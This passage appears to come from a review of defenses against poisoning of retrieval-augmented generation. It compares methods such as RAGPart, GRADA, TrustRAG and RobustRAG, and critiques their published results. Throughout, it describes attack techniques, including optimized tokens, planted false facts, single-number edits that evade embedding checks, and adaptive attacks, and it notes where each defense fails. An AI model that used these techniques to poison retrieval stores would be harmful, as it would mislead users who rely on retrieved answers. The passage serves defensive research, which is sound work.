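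Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defenses with four retrievers on Natural Questions and FiQA. For each question, they picked three random documents, treated them as malicious and altered them so that the retriever would return them. The table averages the results over the retrievers. The first four rows give the percentage of questions for which the system returned at least one malicious document, and the last row gives the percentage for which it returned at least one relevant document without an attack.

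| | Natural Questions: no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask | FiQA: no defense | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized tokens in one place | 44 | 0 | 3 | 54 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimized tokens spread out | 40 | 3 | 6 | 53 | 2 | 3 |
| Question copied into document | 71 | 1 | 6 | 63 | 1 | 3 |
| Fluent paraphrase | 80 | 5 | 7 | 90 | 9 | 6 |
| Relevant document found | 74 | 49 | 61 | 59 | 39 | 44 |

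RAGPart and RAGMask stop most of the attacks, including fluent ones that a perplexity filter misses. Without a defense, attacks using optimized tokens had low success rates partly because the search for tokens was short. When Pathmanathan and colleagues ran a longer search against the retriever Multilingual E5, the attack's success rate rose from 16 to 90 percent, but both defenses still held it to 2 percent or less. A longer search might also succeed against gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, despite its perfect score.

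The last row shows a large loss in ordinary retrieval, although Pathmanathan and colleagues say their defenses preserve it. With RAGPart, the system finds a relevant document for about a third fewer questions. The loss is worst with ANCE on Natural Questions, where the success rate fell from 55 to 18 percent. RAGMask loses less, about 18 percent of successful retrievals on Natural Questions and 25 percent on FiQA.

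Some of this loss seems built into the approach. A long, legitimate article with one paragraph about the size of a court could have the same fragment scores as the catalog page, 0.95 followed by three low ones, and RAGPart would lower its ranking too. RAGMask might delete the paragraph that contains the answer, because hiding it lowers the similarity so much. Fragments of short texts may also have too few words to preserve the topic. Li and colleagues count 79 words in the average Natural Questions passage, so five fragments would have about 16 words each.

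### Text that already belongs near the question

The malicious documents in these tests were random, so they had no connection to the question until the attacker altered them. But an attacker who wants to spread a false fact can write about the right subject from the start. A planted page that gives the area of a basketball court as 5,000 square feet might have fragment scores of 0.74, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.69. Their average is 0.71, slightly above the accurate page's score, so RAGPart would rank the planted page first. RAGMask would find no suspicious tokens, because the page's relevance comes from ordinary words.

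Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They give the example of a document with the false statement that Berlin is the capital of France, which is about as relevant to a question about the French capital as a correct document. They argue that no defense at the retrieval stage can stop such text, because a retriever measures similarity, not truth. That holds for defenses that use only embeddings, but a filter that compares the retrieved texts could at least detect contradictions between them.

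They suggest fixing this by training the retriever with harder negatives, which are texts that look relevant but should rank low. Tran and colleagues list this kind of training among the established ways to make retrievers more robust.

### Training the retriever on poisoned documents

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, tried this with false facts. (A different system from 2025 has the same name, so the year matters.) The first layer of RAGuard (2026) is a small embedding model trained on synthetic poison. A language model rewrote correct passages in three ways, by adding made-up facts, reversing key facts or inserting faulty reasoning. The embedding model then trained on sets of three texts: a question *q*, a correct passage *d*⁺ and a passage *d*⁻ that should rank lower. In 30 percent of the sets, *d*⁻ was a poisoned rewrite of the correct passage, and in the rest it was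 a random clean passage. Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; s(q, d^-) - s(q, d^+) + 0.2\bigr)$$

where *s* is cosine similarity. If the honest court page scores 0.80 and its false rewrite 0.78, the loss is 0.18, and training pushes the two apart until the honest page leads by at least 0.2.

Kumar and colleagues compared this model with one trained only on clean passages. They counted an attack as successful if a poisoned document ranked above the correct one and misled the generator. The table shows the results on Natural Questions without the second layer, with counts calculated from the published rates.

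| Share of documents poisoned | Questions with poison among the results | Successful attacks, clean training | Successful attacks, training on poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 (6.1%) | 3 (9.1%) |
| 10% | 69 | 7 (10.1%) | 5 (7.2%) |
| 20% | 139 | 4 (2.9%) | 9 (6.5%) |
| 30% | 190 | 10 (5.3%) | 13 (6.8%) |

Kumar and colleagues say that training on poison reduces attack success without eliminating it, but their table shows a reduction only at the 10 percent level. At the other three levels, the model trained on poison did worse than the one trained on clean data. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the table gives no evidence of protection, even though the test used the same three kinds of poison as the training. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, with 30 percent of the documents poisoned, attack success was 0.8 percent after clean training and 0.7 percent after training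 on poison.

The training did improve ordinary retrieval. At 10 percent poisoning, the correct passage was among the top five results for 31.9 percent of questions, up from 25.9 percent. Kumar and colleagues caution that the model may have partly memorized which passages go with the training questions.

The protection came from the second layer, which acts when the system writes the answer. It removes each retrieved document in turn, has the generator answer again, and discards the document whose removal most changes the answer or most reduces the model's uncertainty. With this layer, no attack succeeded at either poisoning level tested (10 and 30 percent), whichever retriever the system used. Adding the trained retriever to this layer improved relevance rather than safety. At 10 percent poisoning, it raised the share of questions with the correct passage in the top five from 25.9 to 31.4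 percent.

The second layer can miss two planted documents that agree, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Kumar and colleagues have not yet measured how often such a pair would succeed. They also did not test the PoisonedRAG attack, injected instructions, attacks on questions of opinion, floods of irrelevant documents, hidden trigger phrases, malicious questions, or tokens optimized against the retriever's weights. RAGPart and RAGMask were built partly to counter such optimized tokens, so their results and RAGuard's (2026) concern largely different attacks.

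### Why a changed number barely moves the vector

Training a retriever to rank false text lower is especially hard when the falsehood is a single number. For a version of RAGShield built to check figures, Patil changed one number at a time in government-style passages and compared the embeddings before and after. Over 174 changes, the average cosine similarity was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 gave a similarity of 0.9998. On 100 altered passages from real US tax publications, the average was 0.9996. The size of the change hardly mattered, since edits under 1 percent and over 100 percent both averaged 0.9989 with the first model.

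Patil offers a mathematical explanation. Many models compute the vector of a text by averaging the vectors of its *n* tokens. If an edit changes the vectors of only *t* tokens, and none of them by more than *B*, the average moves by at most

$$\frac{t}{n} B$$

which is small in a long passage. This is not the universal proof that Patil presents it as. A transformer computes each token's vector from the surrounding tokens as well, so a new number can shift all of them, and several recent embedding models use the last token's vector instead of an average. The measured similarities stand without the proof, though they come from only two models.

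*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a broader test. It gave 13 embedding models financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For a question about who owns over 15 percent of a company, for example, one answer gave a stake of 20 percent and the other 5 percent. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, the model that resisted every optimized document, scored 51.4 percent on the main set of questions, which is close to guessing. The basketball question is harder still, because it contains no figure that could favor 4,700 over 5,000.

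Patil also reports that 90 percent of altered figures got past a reimplementation of RAGPart. That result is weak evidence about RAGPart itself, because Patil describes the method as dividing the collection into groups of documents, but RAGPart divides each document into fragments.

Instead of relying on embeddings to catch altered figures, Patil extracts the numbers and compares each one with the same figure in other documents. This caught all 430 altered figures in a test on the tax publications. These were favorable cases, because Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, and the method can only mark a figure as unverified if it appears nowhere else in the store. In a separate test, attackers who knew the method wrote their figures in unusual formats, and 43 of 139 got through because the extractor failed to read them.

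## The case for filtering and reranking what was retrieved

When a user asks for the area of a basketball court, only the few chunks that the retriever returns can affect the answer. A defender can therefore check those chunks instead of every document, comparing them with the question and with one another. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardRAG* that verifying every document in advance is impractical when the store is large or keeps changing.

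A filter at this stage also covers documents that entered the store before the operator installed it, usually without embedding them again. Its mistakes do less lasting harm because a wrongly rejected chunk is missing from one answer, while a page deleted at ingestion is missing from all of them. But the chunks it wrongly rejects are among those most likely to contain the answer, and the filter has to run again for every question.

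Some filters check each chunk for signs of manipulation. Others compare the chunks with one another, and some of these treat close resemblance as a sign of poisoning while others treat it as a sign of reliability.

### Tokens that raise the similarity score

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) proposes searching each retrieved document for the out-of-place tokens that an attacker leaves when tuning the document so the retriever will select it.

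1. GMTP measures how strongly the similarity score depends on each token. For token *t*, this is the length of the gradient

$$g_t = \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t}\, s(q, d) \rVert$$

where *s*(*q*, *d*) is the similarity between question and document and **e** with the subscript *t* is the token's input vector. A high value means that a small change to the token would change the score a lot.

2. It keeps the tokens with above-average values, up to a maximum of ten.
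3. It hides each of these tokens in turn and uses BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, to estimate how probable the original token is in that position.
4. It averages the five lowest probabilities and rejects the document if the result is less than a tenth of the average for genuine, relevant documents.

A model can easily guess the hidden word "feet" in an ordinary sentence about a court that is 94 feet long, but it is unlikely to guess a token that an attacker chose only for its effect on the score. On Natural Questions, the average probability of the hidden tokens was 29 percent for relevant documents, 18 percent for other legitimate documents and 0.02 percent for planted ones.

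Kim and colleagues planted five poisoned documents per question and passed ten retrieved documents to Llama 2 7B. GMTP cut the attack success rate from 80 to 3.5 percent on Natural Questions and from 89.5 to 7.5 percent on HotpotQA. It also caught every poisoned document from an attack that uses a language model to choose more natural tokens, while a perplexity filter caught 21 to 62 percent of them.

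The filter also removes some useful documents. On MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, it lowered a standard score for ranking quality by up to a third when there was no attack.

GMTP also needs the retriever's weights, which an operator who rents an embedding model doesn't have. *Probe-Gradient Reranking for Defending Corpus Poisoning* (2026) can use a substitute model when the real retriever is unavailable. It makes small random changes and lowers the rank of passages whose gradients are unstable under these changes.

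A more serious weakness is that neither method has much to detect in ordinary prose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may miss naturally written false information, which they did not test. They add that an attacker could not be sure that such text would be retrieved. This uncertainty offers little protection, because its subject already makes a well-written page about court dimensions close to the basketball question.

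### Signals inside the reranker

Before a reranker scores a chunk, it computes a vector that represents the question and the chunk together in much more detail than the score does. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, a system that uses this vector to detect poisoning.

CEG-RAG feeds the vectors from the reranker's last layer for all the chunks retrieved for a question to a small detector. The detector estimates whether the set contains poison and which chunks are responsible. It learns to do both from sets labeled only as poisoned or clean, without labels for individual chunks. When it finds poison, the system removes the suspicious chunks and replaces them with lower-ranked ones.

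The project's code page, CyberScienceLab's *CEG-RAG*, gives results for attacks with five planted passages per question. The detector recognized 98 percent of poisoned sets on MS MARCO, 95 percent on Natural Questions and 85 percent on HotpotQA. The table shows the system's answers after the repair as percentages of questions, with the remainder in the last row.

| | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
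|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Correct answer | 50 | 41 | 14 |
| Neither | 39 | 53 | 70 |

Moradi and colleagues report that CEG-RAG reduces the attack success rate by an average of 88.74 percent. The figures on the code page imply a starting rate of 100 percent, so the test probably included only questions where the attack had already worked. Blocking an attack does not guarantee a correct answer. On HotpotQA, the attacker failed on 84 percent of questions, but the user got the right answer on only 14 percent.

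The detector was also trained and tested on the same kind of attack, PoisonedRAG, so these results don't show whether it would detect planted text produced by another method.

### Agreement as a sign of truth

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) observe that planted documents resemble the question more than they resemble the legitimate documents around them. Their method, GRADA, therefore favors documents that have a lot in common with the other results.

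It retrieves ten documents for a model that needs five and links each pair with a weight:

$$w_{ij} = \max\bigl(s_{ij} - \alpha\,(s_{iq} + s_{jq}),\; 0\bigr)$$

Here *s* with the subscripts *i* and *j* is the similarity between two documents, and the other two terms are their similarities to the question. The penalty, with *α* set to 0.4, weakens the links of documents that got into the results by closely resembling the question. GRADA then scores the documents much like PageRank, Google's original method for ranking websites. Each document repeatedly passes its score to its neighbors in proportion to the link weights, so a document ranks high if other well-connected documents resemble it. GRADA sends the top five documents to the generator.

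GRADA cut the attack success rate from 55.7 to 3 percent on Natural Questions and from 59 to 10 percent on HotpotQA, in tests with one planted document per question and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the generator. A version that dropped the penalty and measured similarity with embeddings instead of shared words reduced the rate on Natural Questions only to 26.1 percent. An ordinary reranker left it at 46.5 percent, although *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* finds that reranking can weaken earlier attacks considerably.

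GRADA works less well when the answer depends on documents about different things. One HotpotQA question asks whether two New York buildings are both used for real estate. The unpoisoned documents describe one building each, so they support each other less than two descriptions of the same building would. With no attack, GRADA lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 64 to 50 percent but raised it on Natural Questions from 59 to 62 percent. With GRADA in place, 27 percent of injected instructions still succeeded on HotpotQA, compared with 2 percent on Natural Questions.

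To explain why the method works, Zheng and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.82 among honest documents and 0.35 between planted and honest ones. That gap depends on how the attacker writes. An attacker could copy an honest page about court dimensions and change only the area. Patil's measurements showed that changing a number hardly moves the embedding, so the copy would receive almost the same support as the original. Counting shared words would not help either, because nearly all the words would be the same. None of the four attacks Zheng and colleagues tested worked this way.

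### Similarity as a sign of poison

Like CleanBase, *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) relies on the resemblance between documents planted for the same question. It divides the retrieved documents into two groups by their embeddings and treats a dense group as suspicious. Before deleting that group, it checks how many words the documents share, so that honest documents on the same subject but with different wording can be kept.

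In the second stage, the generator produces relevant information from memory, compares it with the remaining documents, discards conflicting or irrelevant material, and answers from the source it rates more reliable. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. A poison rate of 20 percent means one planted document.

| Poison rate | No defense | Grouping only | Both stages |
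|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73 | 50 | 9 |
| 40% | 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 98 | 19 | 1 |
| 100% | 98 | 6 | 2 |

Grouping works well when an attacker has planted a group of documents, but against a single planted document it can remove unpoisoned text instead. Zhou and colleagues tested one-document attacks in 27 combinations of attack, dataset and generator, and grouping alone raised the attack success rate in nine of them.

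The second stage makes up for this, but it depends on what the generator learned in training. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70 percent of the Natural Questions targets correctly with no documents. It could not do the same for questions about a company's internal files, where people have the most reason to use retrieval.

Other researchers got worse results from TrustRAG. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* that it flagged 55 percent of harmless texts on Natural Questions during a PoisonedRAG attack and 21 percent without one. Zhou and colleagues report that, without an attack, TrustRAG raised the share of correct answers from 71 to 82 percent, but when Kim and colleagues ran it with Llama 2 7B, the share fell from 59.5 to 36 percent. The older generator probably accounts for part of the difference.

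Several other filters treat tight groups of documents as suspicious. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) excludes documents too close to the center of a cluster. GuardRAG deletes a whole group at once and requires no additional training, like RAGDefender, which *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) introduced.

GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five and drops near-copies. It measures the distance from each remaining document to its nearest neighbor, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap. In one example, the distances were between 0.32 and 0.36 for five planted documents and at least 0.61 for the clean ones. GuardRAG set its threshold in the middle of the gap, at 0.49, and grouped documents that were closer together than that. Among groups of three or more, it deletes the group with the best combination of relevance to the question, size and compactness.

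With three planted documents per question on HotpotQA, GuardRAG reduced the attack success rate from 74 to 3 percent for Llama 2 13B and from 32 to 6 percent for GPT-4o. Jiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who generated 15 passages and used feedback from the defense to choose the five that were hardest to group. This attack succeeded on 77 percent of questions without GuardRAG and on 23 percent with it.

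Legitimate documents can form tight groups too. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean store, GuardRAG removed 36 percent of the harmless documents it retrieved, and accuracy fell from 90 to 72 percent. In another case, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted documents gave the wrong county and four legitimate ones gave the right one. GuardRAG put all nine in one group and deleted them, which left only a page of apartment listings. The generator still gave the correct answer, presumably from what it learned in training.

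### When each rule picks the wrong chunk

Suppose the retriever returns five chunks for the basketball question. Any two planted chunks have a similarity of 0.90, because one person produced them all. Any two clean chunks have a similarity of 0.75, and a planted chunk and a clean one have a similarity of 0.60. These numbers are invented. A simplified version of GRADA's rule adds up each chunk's similarity to the other four.

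| Chunks retrieved | Support for a planted chunk | Support for an honest chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Three planted, two honest | 2 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.60 = 3.00 | 0.75 + 3 × 0.60 = 2.55 |
| One planted, four honest | 4 × 0.60 = 2.40 | 3 × 0.75 + 0.60 = 2.85 |

When three of the five chunks are planted, trusting agreement favors the false figure of 5,000 square feet over the correct 4,700, because the planted chunks support one another. In this case, a filter that deletes the tightest group removes all three planted chunks and keeps the two genuine ones.

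When one of the five chunks is planted, the results are reversed. The agreement rule ranks the planted chunk last because it has the least support. The other four chunks now form the tightest group, so a filter that deletes the tightest group leaves the generator with only the false figure.

TrustRAG's check on shared words and GuardRAG's limit on distance are partly meant to prevent this. If they work, the filter keeps the honest chunks but also keeps the planted one, so it achieves nothing. They may fail if all four honest pages closely paraphrase the same rule book, since their similarity could then be 0.90 as well.

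The defender can't choose the rule that suits the attack because they don't know how many chunks the attacker planted. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that GRADA assumes planted documents are a minority and grows weaker as their share rises. They justify testing it with one planted document partly by suggesting that a clustering step could first merge repeated ones. Their agreement rule therefore works best after something like the opposite rule has run. That order makes sense, but it keeps the opposite rule's risk of removing honest documents that happen to be alike.

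Both rules rely on how closely chunks resemble one another, but chunks can be similar either because several people independently described the same court or because one person wrote several pages about it. Provenance could help separate these cases, since four pages from unrelated publishers are better evidence than four from one account. A filter after the retriever can use provenance only if the pipeline has kept each chunk's link to its source.

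### Retrieving more before filtering

An attacker who has planted five documents can fill all the places in the results if the system retrieves five texts, but only a third of them if it retrieves 15. RAGuard (Cheng et al., 2025) therefore retrieves three times as many texts as the generator needs, filters them and passes on the best five that remain.

The filter splits each text into two halves and computes the perplexity of each, since an attacker often joins a part written for the retriever to a part written for the generator. It removes a text if any of three measures is extreme:

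- the difference in perplexity between the halves
- the higher of the two perplexities
- the similarity of the whole text to the question

It sets the limits from a random sample of 1,000 texts in the store. On the last two measures, a text fails if it scores above 97.5 percent of the sample. On the first, a text also fails if it scores below 97.5 percent of the sample.

On Natural Questions, RAGuard (2025) missed 3.8 percent of the planted texts from PoisonedRAG and flagged 2.8 percent of harmless ones. With RAGuard in place, the system answered 99.9 percent of questions correctly, compared with none without a defense. The results changed little when GPT-4 or human writers rephrased the planted texts.

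These results are hard to reconcile with the description of the method. The retriever has already picked the 15 texts most similar to the question out of 2.7 million. Nearly all of them, harmless or planted, should be more similar to it than 97.5 percent of a random sample, so the third test should remove almost everything. The false-positive rates don't fit either. The full system removes a text that fails any of its three tests, so it should flag at least as many harmless texts as a version with only two of them. But the two-test versions flagged 4 to 40 percent of harmless texts on Natural Questions, more than the full system did.

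Cheng and colleagues also prove that the share of correct answers is at least

$$1 - e^{-ck}, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \rho\beta\right)^2 \rho\beta$$

where *k* is the number of texts passed to the generator, *ρ* the share of the store that is poisoned and *β* the share of poison that gets past the filter. The proof assumes that poison is no more common among the retrieved texts than in the whole store, although the attack works by making it far more common there. The guarantee is also close to worthless in practice. With 500 planted texts among 2.68 million, a miss rate of 3.8 percent and *k* at 5, it promises correct answers to at least 0.0003 percent of questions.

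In the test by Zou and colleagues, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 41 percent of HotpotQA questions when *k* was 50, which also seems to conflict with the idea that a larger pool protects the system. But Zou and colleagues passed all 50 texts to the generator without a filter, so it still read the planted ones. RAGuard (2025) uses the extra texts only as candidates, and the generator reads no more than five. Zou and colleagues also counted the attacker's answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues mainly counted correct ones.

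Jiao and colleagues separated the effect of the larger pool from the effect of the filter. They used HotpotQA with three planted documents per question and Llama 2 13B as the generator. The figures are percentages of questions.

| | Attack succeeds | Answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 documents, no filter | 76 | 22 |
| 10 documents, no filter | 74 | 26 |
| 5 documents, then GuardRAG's filter | 8 | 60 |
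| 10 documents, then GuardRAG's filter | 3 | 86 |

Doubling the pool did almost nothing by itself, which agrees with the result from Zou and colleagues. The filter provided most of the protection. With the filter in place, the larger pool greatly increased the number of correct answers because it supplied unpoisoned documents to replace the deleted ones.

That supply is limited. RAGuard's (2025) accuracy began to fall when an attacker planted more than seven texts per question. Cheng and colleagues explain that most questions have no more than five relevant honest texts in the store, so retrieving more texts brings in irrelevant ones.

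Zheng and colleagues similarly say that retrieving at least twice as many documents as the generator needs keeps the planted ones from forming a majority. This holds only if the attacker plants few enough. In a pool of ten, five planted documents make a tie, and an attacker who plants ten could fill the pool. Cheng and colleagues consider planting that many impractical because the documents would be expensive to produce and likely to attract attention. But the expense is small now that a language model can write ten short passages in seconds, and planted pages attract attention only if somebody monitors what enters the store.

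## The case for making the generator robust

A single well-written page that gives the area of a basketball court as 5,000 square feet can get past every defense described so far. A defender who expects some such pages to reach the generator can still limit how much any one of them changes the answer.

An ordinary pipeline has no such limit. The model reads all the chunks together, so a planted chunk can change how it interprets the rest. The attack in *DenialRAG*, for example, uses a passage that mentions the correct answer but describes it as an old mistake. This gives the model a reason to dismiss the correct answer when it appears in an honest chunk.

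### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which keeps passages apart while the model reads them. The system splits the top-k passages into groups, with one passage per group by default. The model answers the question from each group alone or says it doesn't know. This takes an extra model call per group. The system then combines the answers under a rule that caps each group's influence.

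A planted passage can therefore corrupt only the answer from its own group, whether it contains a command or a false fact, and nobody has to recognize it as planted. (Several models voting on one shared context would not have this property, because they would all read the planted passage.)

#### Counting the votes

The rule is simplest when the possible answers are fixed in advance, as in a multiple-choice test. Suppose the retriever returns ten unpoisoned passages about the basketball court. Seven lead the model to answer 4,700, one contains an error that leads it to answer 5,000, and two support neither answer. The attacker wants the system to answer 5,000.

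The retriever still returns only ten passages, so each planted passage replaces a genuine one. In the worst case, the replaced passage supported the right answer, 4,700, which then loses a vote while the false answer, 5,000, gains one.

| Planted passages | Votes for 4,700 | Votes for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The general rule counts only the votes of the honest passages that remain. If the attacker plants *k*′ passages, the leading answer is safe when

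$$n_1 - n_2 > k'$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the honest votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. The attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up, which is too few to catch up. With two planted passages, the honest lead is 5 − 1 = 4, which is more than two. With three, it is 4 − 1 = 3, which is not more than three, so the guarantee is lost.

The ranking of the honest passages also matters, because planted passages push out the lowest-ranked ones. If the two passages that support neither answer rank last, the correct answer still wins 6 votes to 4 against three planted passages, and the attacker needs a fourth to force a tie.

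This guarantee covers attackers who know the whole system and can write anything. Most defenses at earlier stages are supported only by tests against particular attacks. But the rule protects whichever answer leads among the honest passages, even if that answer is wrong.

#### Combining answers in free text

Most questions have no fixed list of answers, so a simple vote would count "4,700 square feet" and "an NBA court covers 4,700" as different answers. Xiang and colleagues propose two ways to solve this problem.

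The first counts keywords. The system extracts words and phrases from each answer and counts each one once per answer. It keeps those that appear in at least a fifth of the answers or in three answers, whichever is fewer, and the model writes the final answer from these keywords alone. With ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of them, so a single planted passage cannot get "5,000" onto the list.

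In the example above it could, because a legitimate page already gives that figure. The model would then receive both 4,700 and 5,000, in alphabetical order and without their counts. The threshold also falls when fewer passages answer the question. With five answers or fewer, a keyword needs to appear only once, so every keyword is kept.

The second method combines the answers as the model writes them. For each new token, the system adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when it reads each passage alone. No passage can add more than 1 to a token's total. If the top token leads the next one by a set margin, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the token that the model would choose without any retrieved text. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, while the keyword method works with any model.

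#### How many questions the guarantee covers

Xiang and colleagues measured the percentage of questions for which they could prove that the answer would stay correct no matter what one planted passage contained. They used ten passages from Google Search per question, with Mistral 7B as the generator. RealtimeQA is a collection of questions about recent news.

| | Correct without an attack | Provably correct with one planted passage |
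|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81 | 71 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 71 | 38 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 61 | 26 |
| Natural Questions, token by token | 62 | 29 |

The proof covers far fewer questions when the answers are free text. Actual attacks did less damage than the proof allows for. The keyword method still answered 72 percent of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly when Xiang and colleagues planted a false fact or an injected instruction. But an operator can't calculate the guarantee for a live answer, because doing so requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be unpoisoned.

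Coverage is low partly because few passages contain the answer. In similar Google results, only 31 percent of the passages for Natural Questions and 26 percent for RealtimeQA stated it word for word. If three of ten passages support the right answer and the rest support nothing, one planted passage can at worst replace a supporting one, and the right answer still wins by 2 votes to 1. Two planted passages can replace two supporting ones, and the wrong answer then wins by 2 to 1. Xiang and colleagues say that no method relying on the passages alone can be reliable unless the useful honest ones outnumber the planted ones.

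This helps to explain a poor result in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), where one planted passage succeeded on 43 percent of Natural Questions targets despite a defense of this type. The system retrieved five passages, which left fewer votes from unpoisoned passages. If it also used the published keyword threshold, the filter would have removed nothing.

### Using contradictions and rank

Reducing each answer to keywords also loses information, especially in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a task of writing short biographies with Mistral 7B, RobustRAG's keyword method scored 58.6 out of 100, compared with 72.9 for an undefended system. The paper's own method scored 73.5. It uses the separate answers only to choose documents, then gives the model the chosen documents in full.

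1. The model answers the question from each document alone. The system drops documents that lead to "I don't know".
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The result is a graph in which a link joins two documents if their answers contradict each other.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents with no links between them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
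4. The generator reads that set together and writes the final answer.

If the largest sets without a contradiction among five documents are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, the system chooses the first because document 3 ranks above document 5. For longer lists, it draws 20 random pairs of documents, favoring high-ranked documents, and treats each pair as one document.

#### Whether rank deserves trust

In RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues ignored rank because an attacker can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RobustRAG, argue that search engines have spent two decades making rank difficult to manipulate. This is plausible for web search, but in a company's document store, rank usually measures similarity to the question, which an attacker tries to increase.

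Their experiments are inconclusive. They reordered Google's results with a reranker that scores relevance and put the planted document at whatever rank they wanted to test. With 50 documents per question, the attack success rate on RealtimeQA was about 22 percent when the planted document came first and 1 percent when it came last. RobustRAG did better when the planted document came first.

Another test shows how much of the protection comes from checking for contradictions. Shen and colleagues reversed the checker's verdicts at random, up to half of the time, when the verdicts carry no information. The table gives the percentage of RealtimeQA questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly when one of the ten documents contained an injected instruction.

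| | Planted document first | Planted document last |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 49 | 12 |
| ReliabilityRAG, random verdicts | 55 | 51 |
| ReliabilityRAG, working checker | 68 | 60 |

When the planted document came last, most of the improvement remained even when the checker's verdicts were random, so it must have come from the other steps, such as passing on fewer documents and preferring those near the top. The checker mattered more when the planted document came first.

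#### What the theorem assumes

Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof has four main conditions:

- The attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents.
- The checker wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers with a probability below *μ*/*m*, where *m* is the number of honest documents and *μ* is a constant below one half.
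- The checker seldom misses a contradiction between an honest answer and a planted one.
- The checker's errors are independent of one another.

With 15 documents, three of them planted, and *μ* at one quarter, the checker may raise a false alarm on at most 2.1 percent of honest pairs and miss about a quarter of the real contradictions. The first limit becomes stricter as the number of documents grows. Even when the checker meets it, the proof's bound on the chance of failure includes the term

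$$e^{-\mu(m-1)/6} = e^{-0.25 \times 11/6} \approx 0.63$$

so the theorem guarantees very little at this size. The simulations are more informative. With false alarms on 5 percent of honest pairs and misses on 20 to 40 percent of the others, planted documents rarely entered the selected set until they made up more than about three of ten documents or seven of 20. But the simulations also treat the errors as independent. One badly worded honest answer could seem to contradict all the others.

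The more basic assumption is that honest documents agree. A store may contain three honest pages that lead to 4,700 square feet and three that lead to 4,520, the area under international rules. If an attacker adds four pages that say 5,000, the planted pages are a minority but still form the largest set without a contradiction, even if the checker is perfect. Shen and colleagues prove that, with a perfect checker, the method keeps exactly the honest documents whenever these are in the majority, but their proof also assumes that the honest documents are consistent with each other.

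Shen and colleagues acknowledge that questions with several valid answers are a limitation. They suggest that a future version could present each view or ask the user what they meant. Asking which league the user has in mind would solve the basketball case.

Newer work still requires an honest majority but no longer compares answers. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document shifts the internal state of a separate model and removes the documents whose shifts differ from the majority's. Its guarantee also requires planted and honest documents to produce clearly different shifts.

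### Using what the model knows

If all the retrieved passages give 5,000 as the size of an NBA court, no vote or comparison among them can recover the right answer, but a model that learned the correct size in training could. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG's second stage both rely on this possibility. AstuteRAG has the model write down relevant information from its training and weigh it against the retrieved documents.

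How well this works depends heavily on the model. *DenialRAG* tested AstuteRAG against its own one-document attack on Natural Questions. The attack success rate fell from 69 to 8 percent with GPT-5.2, but only from 89 to 77 percent with Mistral 7B. With DeepSeek-V4-flash, it rose from 60 to 62 percent. DeepSeek's model is recent too, so the difference probably isn't only in how much the models know. For the defense to work, a model also has to rely on its memory over a confidently worded document.

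AstuteRAG can make an attack more effective. Shen and colleagues ran it on a small Llama model with an injected instruction in the top-ranked document. The model answered 3 percent of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 48 percent with no defense.

InstructRAG has the model reason about the evidence before it answers. According to Tran and colleagues, the model writes out how the answer follows from the documents, and these explanations are then used as examples in the prompt or as training data. Such reasoning could catch errors that comparing embeddings cannot. For example, the honest court page gives only the dimensions, but a model that multiplies them will find that the 5,000 on another page must be wrong.

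But the model does this reasoning with the planted text in its context. With InstructRAG, Mistral 7B answered 70 percent of RealtimeQA questions correctly when there was no attack. According to Shen and colleagues, an injected instruction in the top-ranked document reduced this to 41 percent, and one in the tenth-ranked document reduced it to 11 percent.

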